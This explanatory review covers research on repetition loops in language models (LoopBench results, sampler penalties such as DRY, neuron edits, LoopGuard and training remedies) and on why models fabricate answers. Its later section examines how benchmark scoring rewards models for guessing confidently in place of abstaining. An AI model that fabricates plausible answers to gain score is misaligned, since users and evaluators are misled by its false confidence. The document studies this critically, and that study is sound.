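Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, introduced LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to make models loop. Three of its seven tasks are calculations to hundreds of digits: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The others are truth-teller puzzles, logical paradoxes, path planning and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between rods. The prompts include instructions to write out every step. One Tower of Hanoi problem has 20 disks and takes 1,048,575 moves to solve, although the model may describe the pattern instead.

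The benchmark separates numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. The table gives the percentage of answers that contain each kind of loop. Open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and commercial ones at their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 27.8 | 13.4 |
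| gpt-oss-20B | 13.7 | 8.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8 | 0.6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6, thinking | 15.0 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4 | 0.3 |

Models loop far more often on LoopBench than on ordinary tests. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped in 62% of its LoopBench answers but only 6.7% of its answers to the 2025 AIME. Statement loops were rare in models without reasoning training, such as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. This fits the explanation that reasoning models learn circular steps from training texts full of restating and backtracking.

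Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model, but some of them may be correct answers. One sample problem in the paper is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point. For a model that treats each digit as a token, those zeros would count as a loop.

Temperature also affected the two kinds of loop differently. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 cut the statement loops of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 61.4% to 3.9%, but only halved its numerical loops, to 14.9%. In Phi-4-reasoning, the same change increased numerical loops from 19.7% to 38.9%.

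### What happens inside the model

Duan and colleagues also measured how the entropy of the model's token probabilities changes when a loop begins. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one token has all the probability. It varied widely during normal reasoning, then dropped close to zero at the start of a loop.

The researchers also compared the model's internal vectors for the same token in successive repetitions and found that they became almost identical. The logits are computed from these vectors, so the model gives nearly the same probabilities in each repetition. The model attended mostly to the beginning of the text and the latest 128 tokens. Once the recent text consists of repetitions, a model that attends mainly to it has little else to draw on. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes repetition as a low-entropy state that sustains itself and is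 hard to leave.

Statement loops often begin before any sentence repeats exactly. Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors over each sentence, sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity and tracked how the model moved from group to group. In the answers they examined, the model was already cycling through the same groups while the wording still varied. Many of these sentences contained "Wait", "But" or "Maybe" and expressed doubt about an earlier step.

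To test whether these states can predict a loop, the researchers trained a classifier on them and applied it to eight models. Depending on the model, it gave a warning before the exact repetition began in 64% to 76% of looping answers, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of normal answers. The states therefore contain an early sign of looping, but a sentence such as "Wait, let me check again" can also be part of sound reasoning.

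### Loops in newer tests

The commercial models in the LoopBench table date from 2025, so their rates are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026. Tests from 2026 show that loops are still common in open models, especially small ones. In *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B wrote long, repetitive chains of thought in several languages. It repeated itself most on the tasks where it performed worst, so the extra text didn't lead to better answers.

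Output format also affects how often models loop. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) compared requests for prose with requests for structured output at default settings. Qwen3-4B never looped in prose but looped in 21% of structured answers. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7% of prose answers and 16% of structured ones. Structured text repeats the same punctuation and field names by design, so the model has more repeated text to copy.

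*Jais 3* (2026) describes six new models for Arabic and English and gives their loop rates after each stage of training. The researchers tested them on 3,061 prompts, mostly mathematics, code and chat, at three temperatures between 0.1 and 0.6. Instruction tuning raised the average rate from 8.2% to 13.8%. Later stages, including one designed to remove loops, lowered it to 0.6%. Further training can therefore lower a high loop rate, even in a small model.

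### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant relation between looping and size. Comparing models only within the same family and separating the two kinds of loop makes the LoopBench results look less contradictory. The table gives percentages at a temperature of 0.6.

| Family | Kind of loop | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B |
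|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Statement | 44.9 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Numerical | 17.1 | 19.1 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 | Statement | 10.4 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 | Numerical | 18.9 | 22.0 | 26.4 |

Statement loops become less common as model size increases in both families. The smallest model also has the highest rate at temperatures of 0.1 and 1. Numerical loops follow no consistent pattern, and in Qwen3 they become more common with size. The decline in statement loops is therefore not visible in the combined totals, which are 29.3%, 27.4% and 30.7% for Qwen3. The AIME problems used by Pipis and colleagues don't require hundreds of digits, so the loops in that study were probably mostly repeated statements.

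Comparing models from different families also hides the effect of size, because training can matter more. In experiments by Pipis and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped nearly four times as often as OpenThinker3 7B. The six *Jais 3* models allow a cleaner comparison because they all had the same fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the loop rate was 31.1% for the smallest model, with 0.9 billion parameters, and 5.4% for the largest, with 375 billion, though it didn't fall with every increase in size. After the later stages that reduced looping, the smallest model had the lowest rate.

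Larger models seem to loop less even when they fail to solve a problem, so their higher success rate doesn't fully explain the difference. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) looked only at failed answers to the 2025 AIME and counted those in which the model kept returning to a line of reasoning it had already rejected. Under greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of failures for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 52% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

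The decoding settings also differed. Duan and colleagues applied a mild penalty for repeated tokens to all the open models, while Pipis and colleagues used none. The penalty probably lowered the LoopBench rates, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, since statement loops were still less common in larger models when it was applied.

The two papers also seem to disagree about distillation, perhaps because they made different comparisons. Duan and colleagues found that distillation was unrelated to looping. One of their examples is a Qwen3-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which looped about half as often as the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Pipis and colleagues compared distilled models with their own teachers. A distilled model can loop more than its teacher but less than another model of its own size.

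With thinking on, the Gemma 4 results are an exception to the rule that larger models loop less. The two larger models looped more than the two smaller ones, even if some of the 31B model's soft loops were false alarms. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the smaller models nearly always finished, while the larger ones failed in about two thirds of their runs on the difficult prompts. With thinking off, the smaller models looped 15 times in 128 runs and the larger ones five times.

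The smaller models could finish without having the right answer, since a list can reach number 88 by repeating Volans. The larger models more often got stuck checking a fact they couldn't recall. The proposition by Pipis and colleagues may explain why size doesn't prevent this. A larger model usually has fewer steps it can't tell apart, so it is more likely to find the right one. But when it doesn't know the title of an episode, many titles remain plausible, and "no, let me start again" can still be more likely than any one of them.

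## Stopping repetition: samplers, penalties and edits to the model

If a model lists Volans 41 times, rewording the request isn't a reliable fix. When Lazaridis and colleagues rephrased four of their list prompts, the Gemma 4 models still looped in 46 of 256 answers.

A grammar doesn't prevent loops either, because a repeated record is as valid as a new one. The program could remove each name from the permitted values once the model has used it, but the developer would need the full list of names to do this, and so wouldn't need a model to write the list.

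None of the studies below tested a soft prompt against loops, so it is unknown whether one would help. It may not, because attention to a prompt tends to shrink as the answer grows, while the attention that supports a loop can grow with every repetition. Researchers have had more success changing how the software picks tokens or changing the model itself.

### When a loop can no longer end

Chen and Wang, in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, start with a loop that is already running and work out what could end it. As long as the model stays in the loop, the text so far is known exactly: an opening, then n copies of the same passage. The probability of each next token is therefore a fixed number, which researchers can calculate by giving the model the repeated text. If the passage has L tokens, and q_(n,l) is the probability that the software picks its l-th token again after n copies, the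 probability of another full copy is

Q_n = q_(n,1) · q_(n,2) · … · q_(n,L)

The probability that a loop with k copies produces at least m more is

Q_k · Q_(k+1) · … · Q_(k+m−1)

Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token record and gives each token a probability of 0.99. If the software draws from the whole vocabulary, Q, the probability of repeating the whole record once more, is about 0.90. The loop has a 13% chance of lasting another 20 copies and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting another 100.

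With top-p 0.9, the loop is certain to continue. The loop token's probability of 0.99 already exceeds 0.9, so the software discards every other token and rescales 0.99 to 1. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If every position in the passage stays locked, the loop runs until the length limit. Without truncation, no position locks, because softmax gives every token with a finite logit a nonzero probability.

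| Decoding rule | When a position locks |
|---|---|
| No truncation | Never |
| Top-p 0.9 | The loop token has a probability of at least 0.9 |
| Temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.9 | Always from a probability of about 0.82 |
| Min-p 0.1, which drops tokens less than a tenth as likely as the top one | The loop token is more than ten times as likely as any other |
| Greedy | The loop token is the most likely one |

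To see how often this happens, Chen and Wang repeated 150 passages up to 200 times in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Under top-p 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model, were locked throughout the last ten copies. Half of the ordinary sentences had locked at every position after 5 to 71 copies.

Turning truncation off is a poor remedy, though, because the chance of leaving the loop may still be tiny. After 200 copies of the repeated text, the typical chance of leaving during the next copy ranged from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 6,300. When Qwen3-4B wrote 360 structured answers at a temperature of 0.6, 59 looped to the limit of 3,000 tokens with the default settings and 53 did so without truncation. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the number to 24. It also ended all such loops in Llama-3.1-8B, but that model then produced only 47% of the list items requested,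 compared with 66% by default.

### Fixed penalties and growing ones

The usual remedy is to lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If the software subtracts d from the loop token's logit and leaves the other tokens alone, the token's probability q becomes

q′ = q e^(−d) / (q e^(−d) + 1 − q)

With d = 2, a probability of 0.99 falls to 0.93, which is still above 0.9, so top-p 0.9 still locks the position. A probability of 0.98 falls to 0.87, and the position is no longer locked. The penalty thus raises the locking threshold from 0.9 to about 0.985. Subtracting 1 instead would raise it to 0.961, and subtracting 3 would raise it to 0.9945. In most of the eleven models, the preference for the loop kept growing well past these values. After 200 copies, the typical loop token had a probability of 0.9975 in the least affected model and more than 0.9999999 in the most affected.

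A presence penalty subtracts the same amount whether a token has appeared once or a hundred times. A frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each earlier occurrence, so it can grow larger than the token's score advantage over the alternatives. For a repeated token with a probability of 0.9999, the total penalty has to exceed about 7. A penalty of 0.5 per occurrence exceeds that after 15 copies of the repeated text, if the token occurs once per copy and the alternatives haven't appeared before.

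However, llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, counts only the last 64 tokens by default. A token that occurs once in a repeated 20-token passage can appear at most four times in that window, so its penalty never exceeds 2. In ten of the eleven models, a frequency penalty with this window left 56% to 99% of the passages locked, and a presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100%. When the frequency penalty counted the whole text, no passage was still locked at the end.

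The multiplicative penalty, often called the repetition penalty, divides positive logits by a factor and multiplies negative ones by it. Its strength depends on where zero lies on the model's logit scale. With a factor of 1.1, a logit of 11 drops by 1 and a logit of 22 drops by 2. Adding 11 to every logit would leave the unpenalized probabilities unchanged but double the penalty on a token whose logit was 11.

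A method for stopping loops must also keep the answer usable. In Llama-3.1-8B, a growing frequency penalty of 0.1 cut the loops that reached the limit from 54 to 7, but the share of requested items fell from 66% to 43% and the share of valid JSON from 13% to 4%. Structured text needs the same commas and quotation marks throughout, and the penalty makes them less and less likely. In Qwen3-4B, a multiplicative penalty of 1.1 over 4,096 tokens cut such loops from 59 to 22, while the share of requested items rose from 34% to 53% and valid JSON from 27% to 51%. Evidently, a penalty too weak to break an established loop can still prevent many loops from starting.

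Stronger penalties can ruin answers to unrelated tasks. Lazaridis and colleagues set a multiplicative penalty of 1.30 and asked Gemma 4 E4B for a long Rust program 30 times. In 22 of the runs, the answer reached the length limit with increasingly broken syntax. Such a program has to use the command "writeln!" many times, but the penalty made that command less likely, so the model wrote "writable!", which doesn't exist. The penalty also turned a standard refusal into "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 didn't cause these errors, and the 31B model's code was unaffected even at 1.30.

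The milder setting didn't solve the problem with difficult lists. With thinking on and a limit of 8,000 tokens, the 26B model's failures fell from 34 to 19 out of 48 runs, but the 31B model's fell only from 32 to 30.

### Penalizing sequences instead of tokens

A penalty on single tokens applies equally to a comma in a good list and a comma in a loop. DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already occurred. Philipp Weidmann released it in 2024, and llama.cpp and other programs adopted it before anyone had tested it under controlled conditions. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test.

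Before each draw, the program looks for an earlier passage that matches the most recent tokens. If it finds one, it lowers the logit of the token that came next in that passage. For a match of M tokens, where M is at least 2, the default penalty is

0.8 · 1.75^(M−2)

The penalty is 0.8 for a match of two tokens, 4.3 for five and 70 for ten. Other tokens keep their logits, so DRY does little until a repetition has started.

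Weidmann and colleagues measured how often a new token extended a repeated run of at least four tokens. In about 16,600 answers from three models, DRY lowered this rate from 12.4% to 6.5%. The multiplicative penalty lowered it to 8.3%, the frequency penalty to 9.7% and the presence penalty to 11.2%. A control that altered logits equally often, without looking for matches, had almost no effect. Forbidding all repeated sequences of a certain length lowered the rate to 4.3%, but on Llama-3-70B this ban also lowered scores on tests of knowledge and school mathematics by more than ten points.

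Much legitimate text also repeats short sequences. For example, every turn in a script may begin with a line break, a speaker's name and a colon. DRY therefore has sequence breakers, which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. A match can't extend back past a breaker, and DRY never penalizes the breakers themselves. When Weidmann and colleagues switched this protection off, DRY wrongly penalized structural tokens more than 23 times as often.

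The protection also shields some loops. Consider a model that keeps repeating the record `{"name":"Volans","by":"Plancius"}`. Quotation marks interrupt it every few tokens, so no match can grow long, even after a hundred copies. If the longest stretch between breakers has g tokens, a match can have at most g − 1, and the penalty can never exceed

0.8 · 1.75^(g−3)

Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every g tokens of repeated sentences and confirmed that DRY then acts as a fixed penalty, with a threshold above which the loop stays locked. DRY applies no penalty to stretches shorter than three tokens. The table covers passages that were locked under top-p 0.9 alone.

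| Tokens between breakers | Largest DRY penalty | Probability that still locks | Passages still locked with DRY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.952 | 98% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.973 | 94% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 0.998 | 61% |
| 8 | 13.1 | 0.9999998 | 0.2% |

When the separators were semicolons, which aren't breakers, DRY stopped the repetition in every passage. In free writing by six models, all 199 loops that occurred with DRY on had at most seven tokens between breakers. JSON records, short dialogue lines and key-value lists all have breakers this close together, and the models looped most in structured text. Removing the breakers ended the loops but cut the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% in Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% in Llama-3.1-8B.

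### Counting the copies

Chen and Wang's solution keeps the breakers and adds a second signal, the number of times the same thing has happened. The program takes the last 24 tokens, ignoring breakers, and counts how often the same 24 tokens have already led to the token it is considering. If that count c is at least 2, the penalty is

0.8 · 3^(c−2)

This gives penalties of 0.8, 2.4, 7.2, 21.6 and 64.8 for counts of two to six. Across all eleven models, the largest penalty needed to unlock a position was 37.6, so a count of six was enough. The count covers only the last 4,096 tokens, which limits how high it can go, but this matters only for repeated passages of many hundreds of tokens.

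They tested the count term on five models, which wrote 1,800 structured answers with each sampler. The last two columns of the table show the percent accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Sampler | Answers with a loop | Loops reaching the limit | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 348 | 319 | 83.0 | 50.2 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8 | 38.8 |
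| DRY with count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4 | 39.4 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2 | 49.2 |

The 34 remaining loops in the third row all ended on their own. Some exact loops turned into drifting ones, where the lines differ slightly. In Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that had no exact loop but consisted mostly of near-duplicate lines rose from 8.9% to 12.2% when the count term was added to DRY. The share of answers with either kind of repetition still fell from 21.1% to 14.4%.

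The accuracy columns show that DRY itself lowered the two models' scores by between 2.5 and 14.2 points on MATH-500 and the easier school problems of GSM8K. A derivation has to repeat expressions, and DRY's length-based penalty makes the model less likely to do so. In one problem Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) correctly, then gave the final answer as (a + 5)(a + 2). More often it reached the token limit before finishing, as it did on 58 of the 85 MATH-500 problems it lost with DRY.

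Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy. Llama-3-70B solved 92.1% of GSM8K without DRY and 92.0% with it. They used a much larger model and let DRY look back only 1,024 tokens, a quarter of Chen and Wang's setting. The shorter limit explains at most part of the difference, because Qwen3-4B still scored 9.2 points below its default on MATH-500 with the 1,024-token limit. Larger models may give the right token a high enough probability to withstand the penalty, but nobody has run both papers' tests on the same range of models.

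DRY also interferes when the user wants repetition. On twelve tasks such as copying a sentence eight times, success fell from over 90% to about 10%. The count term alone preserved more of this ability. On a stricter set of tasks, Qwen succeeded 126 times out of 160 by default, 76 with the count term and 29 with DRY. But DRY also pushes the model towards new items, and four of the five models produced 4 to 6.5 points more of the requested list items with it than with the count term alone. Chen and Wang therefore recommend the combination for long lists and the count term alone for reasoning and copying.

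### Editing a few neurons

Samplers counteract the model's tendency to loop at every token but don't remove it. Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove it by editing the weights of the Gemma 4 models. They recorded a looping answer and estimated, for each neuron in a promising layer, how much the probability of the loop token would change without that neuron. They then switched off, reversed or amplified the highest-ranked neurons and kept the edits that worked best on complete answers. In the 26B model, which divides much of its computation among small subnetworks called experts, they switched off experts instead.

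The researchers then tested the edits, without changing them further, on six other prompts with new random seeds. The table gives the number of looping answers out of 96 for each model.

| Model | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one amplified | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons switched off | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | Three experts switched off | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 13 | 3 |

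In total, loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers, and tests of general ability showed no clear decline. But all of the loops occurred on rephrased versions of prompts that had guided the choice of edits. The two prompts on new subjects, American states and chemical elements, caused no loops before or after the edits, so the test doesn't show whether the edits work on other tasks.

The chosen edit beat all five random edits of the same size for E4B, for E2B with thinking off and for 31B with thinking on. For the 26B model, it was no better than a random edit. With thinking on, the E2B edit had the side effect of reducing the number of answers the model finished by itself from 44 to 33 out of 48.

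With more room to write, the edited larger models looped less but more often got stuck correcting themselves. The edit can stop a model from repeating a wrong episode title, but it doesn't supply the right one. In 48 runs on the difficult lists, exact and list-type loops fell from 17 to 10 in the 26B model and from 26 to 12 in the 31B model. Runs that ended in endless self-correction rose from 17 to 29 and from 6 to 26, so both models failed more often overall than before the edit.

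### Removing the loop from memory

*LoopGuard* changes what the model can attend to, without changing its weights. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. During a loop, this cache fills with near-identical entries. Methods that save memory by keeping the most-attended entries make the repetition worse, because those entries are now the repeated ones.

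LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and long runs of very confident predictions. If at least two of these signs appear together and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated part from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the older text and some of the recent text outside the loop.

LoopGuard's developers tested it on prompts designed to cause loops, including strict JSON extraction from long news articles. Under greedy decoding, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B looped in 93.5% to 100% of cases with a full cache and in 1.3% to 2.7% with LoopGuard. A version that pruned the cache all the time still looped in 80% of cases, so the timing of the pruning mattered a great deal. On ordinary questions about long texts, LoopGuard scored 53.6, slightly above the full cache's 50.5.

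The loop test measured variety and length, so an answer with wrong entries could pass. Both models are also very small. The detector may miss repetition that is worded differently each time, which larger Gemma models produce when they keep correcting themselves.

### Training against repetition

Unlikelihood training, introduced in 2019, is the oldest training remedy for repetition. Ordinary training raises the probability of the right next token, and this method also lowers the probability of tokens already used in the text. It doesn't teach the model what to write instead. Later work puts more emphasis on that, especially at the point where a loop begins.

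Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, show how sensitive the start of a loop is to small changes. They took repetitive answers from a Llama model, replaced only the first two tokens of the loop with other likely ones, and let the model continue. The share of repetitive answers fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding, and from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling. Software can't make this replacement during normal use because nobody knows yet that a loop has begun, but training can because it works from finished answers.

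The same paper separates the risk R of entering a loop from the probability ρ of staying in it at each step. If a loop needs ℓ steps to dominate the text, the chance that it does so is at most R · ρ^ℓ. Halving R halves this limit. For a loop of 60 steps, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the limit from 0.55 R to 0.05 R, or to about a twelfth. Keeping a few good alternatives likely lowers ρ, so it can help more than it might seem.

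The researchers worked with pruned models, which have had weights removed to save computation, because pruning makes repetition worse. After the usual retraining, a pruned Llama-3.1-8B wrote repetitive text in 7.3% of short continuations. Unlikelihood training lowered this to 5.4%. RePAIR, which trains the model to favour a good continuation over its own looping one from the same starting point, lowered it to 2.2%. Adding FOCUS, which discourages the pruned model from favouring tokens to which the original model gave a low probability, lowered it to 0.6%. The model became slightly worse at predicting real text.

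Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* corrects only the token that began each loop. The model generates its own loops, and training makes that token less likely than other plausible tokens at the same position. On hard mathematics and coding prompts, the loop rate in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. *Jais 3* used this method for the training stage that targeted loops, with the same settings for all six models. *DeLoop* (2026) similarly trains agents to prefer a different action over one they have just been repeating.

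Lazaridis and colleagues compared the single-token method with their own weight edits on Qwen3.5-4B. Of 400 prompts chosen to provoke loops, 181 caused them in the original model, 104 after an edit to 100 neurons, and none after training with the single-token method. But after that training, 113 of the 181 prompts still produced answers that ran to the length limit, though without exact repetition. Training for longer brought back some loops and sharply lowered six of seven ability scores. The method also needs plenty of data, and it made no difference on Gemma 4 E4B, which yielded only about a tenth as many training pairs.

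Reinforcement learning can train self-correction directly when the right answer is known. Standard methods penalize every token in a wrong answer equally, even if the model reached the solution and then abandoned it. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DASH, a method that divides each answer at the points where the model commits to a result. It rewards the stretches that lead to the right result and penalizes those that lead away from it. On four sets of mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with DASH averaged 59.5% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the best standard method. The gain is small, but the model also corrected its own wrong results more often. DASH works because the model sometimes reaches the right answer and then abandons it. This can't happen when a model never learned the answer, such as the title of an episode, so the model can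 stop searching only by guessing or by saying that it doesn't know.

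## Why models invent answers to questions that have none

A model that can't recall an episode title can also skip the search and write a plausible title as confidently as a real one. This is a fabrication, an answer with no basis in fact or in the material supplied, which many researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, all wrong.

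### Four kinds of unanswerable question

A question can lack an answer for several reasons, and each calls for a different reply.

| Problem | Example | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the fact | When is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? | "I don't know" |
| A premise is missing | My dog was prescribed 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much should I give her? | Ask for the dog's weight |
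| A premise is false | When did astronomers recognise the 89th constellation? | Say that there are only 88 |
| The task has no solution | Find two even numbers with an odd sum | Say that none exist, and why |

The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models recognise such questions. A web search might turn up Kalai's birthday, but no search can find the dog's weight. The kinds of question also overlap. Nobody knows the answer to "Who introduced Andromeda?", and the question also assumes that a single person did.

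### Writing valid text is harder than checking it

Kalai and colleagues explain fabrication in two parts, one for each main stage of training. For the first stage, text prediction, they assume the training text contains no errors and ask whether a model trained on it would still make errors.

They divide all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test in which half of the examples come from the training text and half are errors picked at random, and a classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as this classifier if we call a response valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The rate at which the model writes errors then satisfies

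err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_class is the share of test examples the model misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses above the threshold and those responses' share of the training text.

The proof is based on the two kinds of mistake a classifier can make. It may accept an error, which means the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. If it accepts a tenth of all errors, the model writes them at least a tenth of the time. The classifier may also reject a valid response. If a fifth of the training text falls below the 1/|E| threshold, a calibrated model also gives a fifth of its probability to such responses. Valid responses account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each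 kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and can't abstain. It gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the true one, which makes up half of the test, so it fails that half. The formula gives an error rate for the model of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

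A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and the formula allows for this through δ. If the training text answers birthday questions 80% of the time, this model has a δ of 0.8, which cancels the bound. But training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave the responses above the threshold too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, and training tends to make such improvements. A model that has learned to predict text well will therefore make up dates, because people who write about birthdays usually state a date.

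### Facts that appear only once

Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or the title of his dissertation wrong, because both appear repeatedly in the training text. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title and year, all wrong.

Kalai and Vempala had already used this contrast to derive a minimum error rate in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the 2025 paper extends that result to questions and the option of not answering. The minimum applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

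The number of facts a model has seen only once matters because it indicates how many the model has never seen. This comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The model may still be right about the facts it saw once, since they are counted only to estimate how many it missed.

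The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, with s = 0.2, m = 364 and δ = 0, the guaranteed error rate is 18% when N is 100 million. It is 7.7% when N is one million, and with 100,000 examples the formula guarantees nothing. The familiar "20%" is therefore a limit for very large collections of text. It is also close to the best possible bound, since the same theorem describes a calibrated algorithm that does hardly any worse.

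Models sometimes invent answers even when the prompt contains all the information they need. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out in its chain of thought and found the single D.

### Why guessing survives later training

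Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning could in principle teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to judge their models discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and "I don't know" scores none, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine were scored this way, including IFEval and the programming test SWE-bench. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit for abstaining, but may still score "I don't know" below a helpful answer with invented details.

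Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four of them right.

| | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 36 |
| Score with 1 for right, 0 for the rest | 60 | 64 |
| Score with 1 for right, −1 for wrong | 60 | 28 |

The guessing model wins under the usual rule, although more than a third of its answers are false. Search tools reduce the number of questions a model can't answer, but when a search finds nothing, guessing still scores better than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to penalize wrong answers.

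The arithmetic proves that guessing raises scores, but it doesn't show how much of a given model's fabrication comes from its developer's pursuit of those scores. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks could also encourage fabrication, even without a leaderboard, if it rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for abstaining.

### Is fabrication inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never fabricate if it answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is a counterexample to some researchers' conclusion that language models will always fabricate, but few people would want it as a chatbot. A useful model has to answer questions that nobody listed in advance, so it has to judge each time whether its answer is good enough.

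*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections of languages (sets of strings), no algorithm can keep its error rate below 100%. The proof relies on an adversary who picks the target language and the order of the examples so that the algorithm never produces a correct new string. The theorem doesn't rule out a reliable chatbot, because nobody chooses a chatbot's training text this way and a chatbot can decline to answer.

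A more serious difficulty is how the 2023 framework defines truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the distribution the training documents come from. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would fabricate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids this by allowing any division of responses into valid ones and errors. But its bound for facts seen once assumes that each fact is independent of the others, and many aren't. A model that has learned that Petrus Plancius introduced several southern constellations can make a better than random guess about another one, so the bound may be too high for such questions.

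The theory also leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt. If a user asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones doesn't count as an error, because errors are defined only in terms of the prompt and the response. Experiments are a better guide to questions with missing or false premises.

### Twenty datasets of unanswerable questions

Kirichenko and colleagues brought together 20 datasets that contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. Some questions had no known answer, rested on a false premise, left out necessary context, or didn't fully specify what the user wanted. Others depended on personal opinion or on events after the model's training. For three of the datasets, they took existing mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. A model might then be asked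 how many apples are left without being told how many there were at the start.

A response counted as an abstention if it expressed ignorance or doubt, or pointed out what was wrong with the question. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The models rarely abstained when they should have answered, so low recall was the main problem. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of well-known unknowns to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

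Size made almost no difference to how well models abstained. Averaged over all datasets, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well as the version with 8 billion. Models that answered more questions correctly weren't reliably better at abstaining either. Those that solved more of the school mathematics problems also recognised more of the incomplete ones, but on questions about recent events, models with more correct answers abstained less often when their information was out of date.

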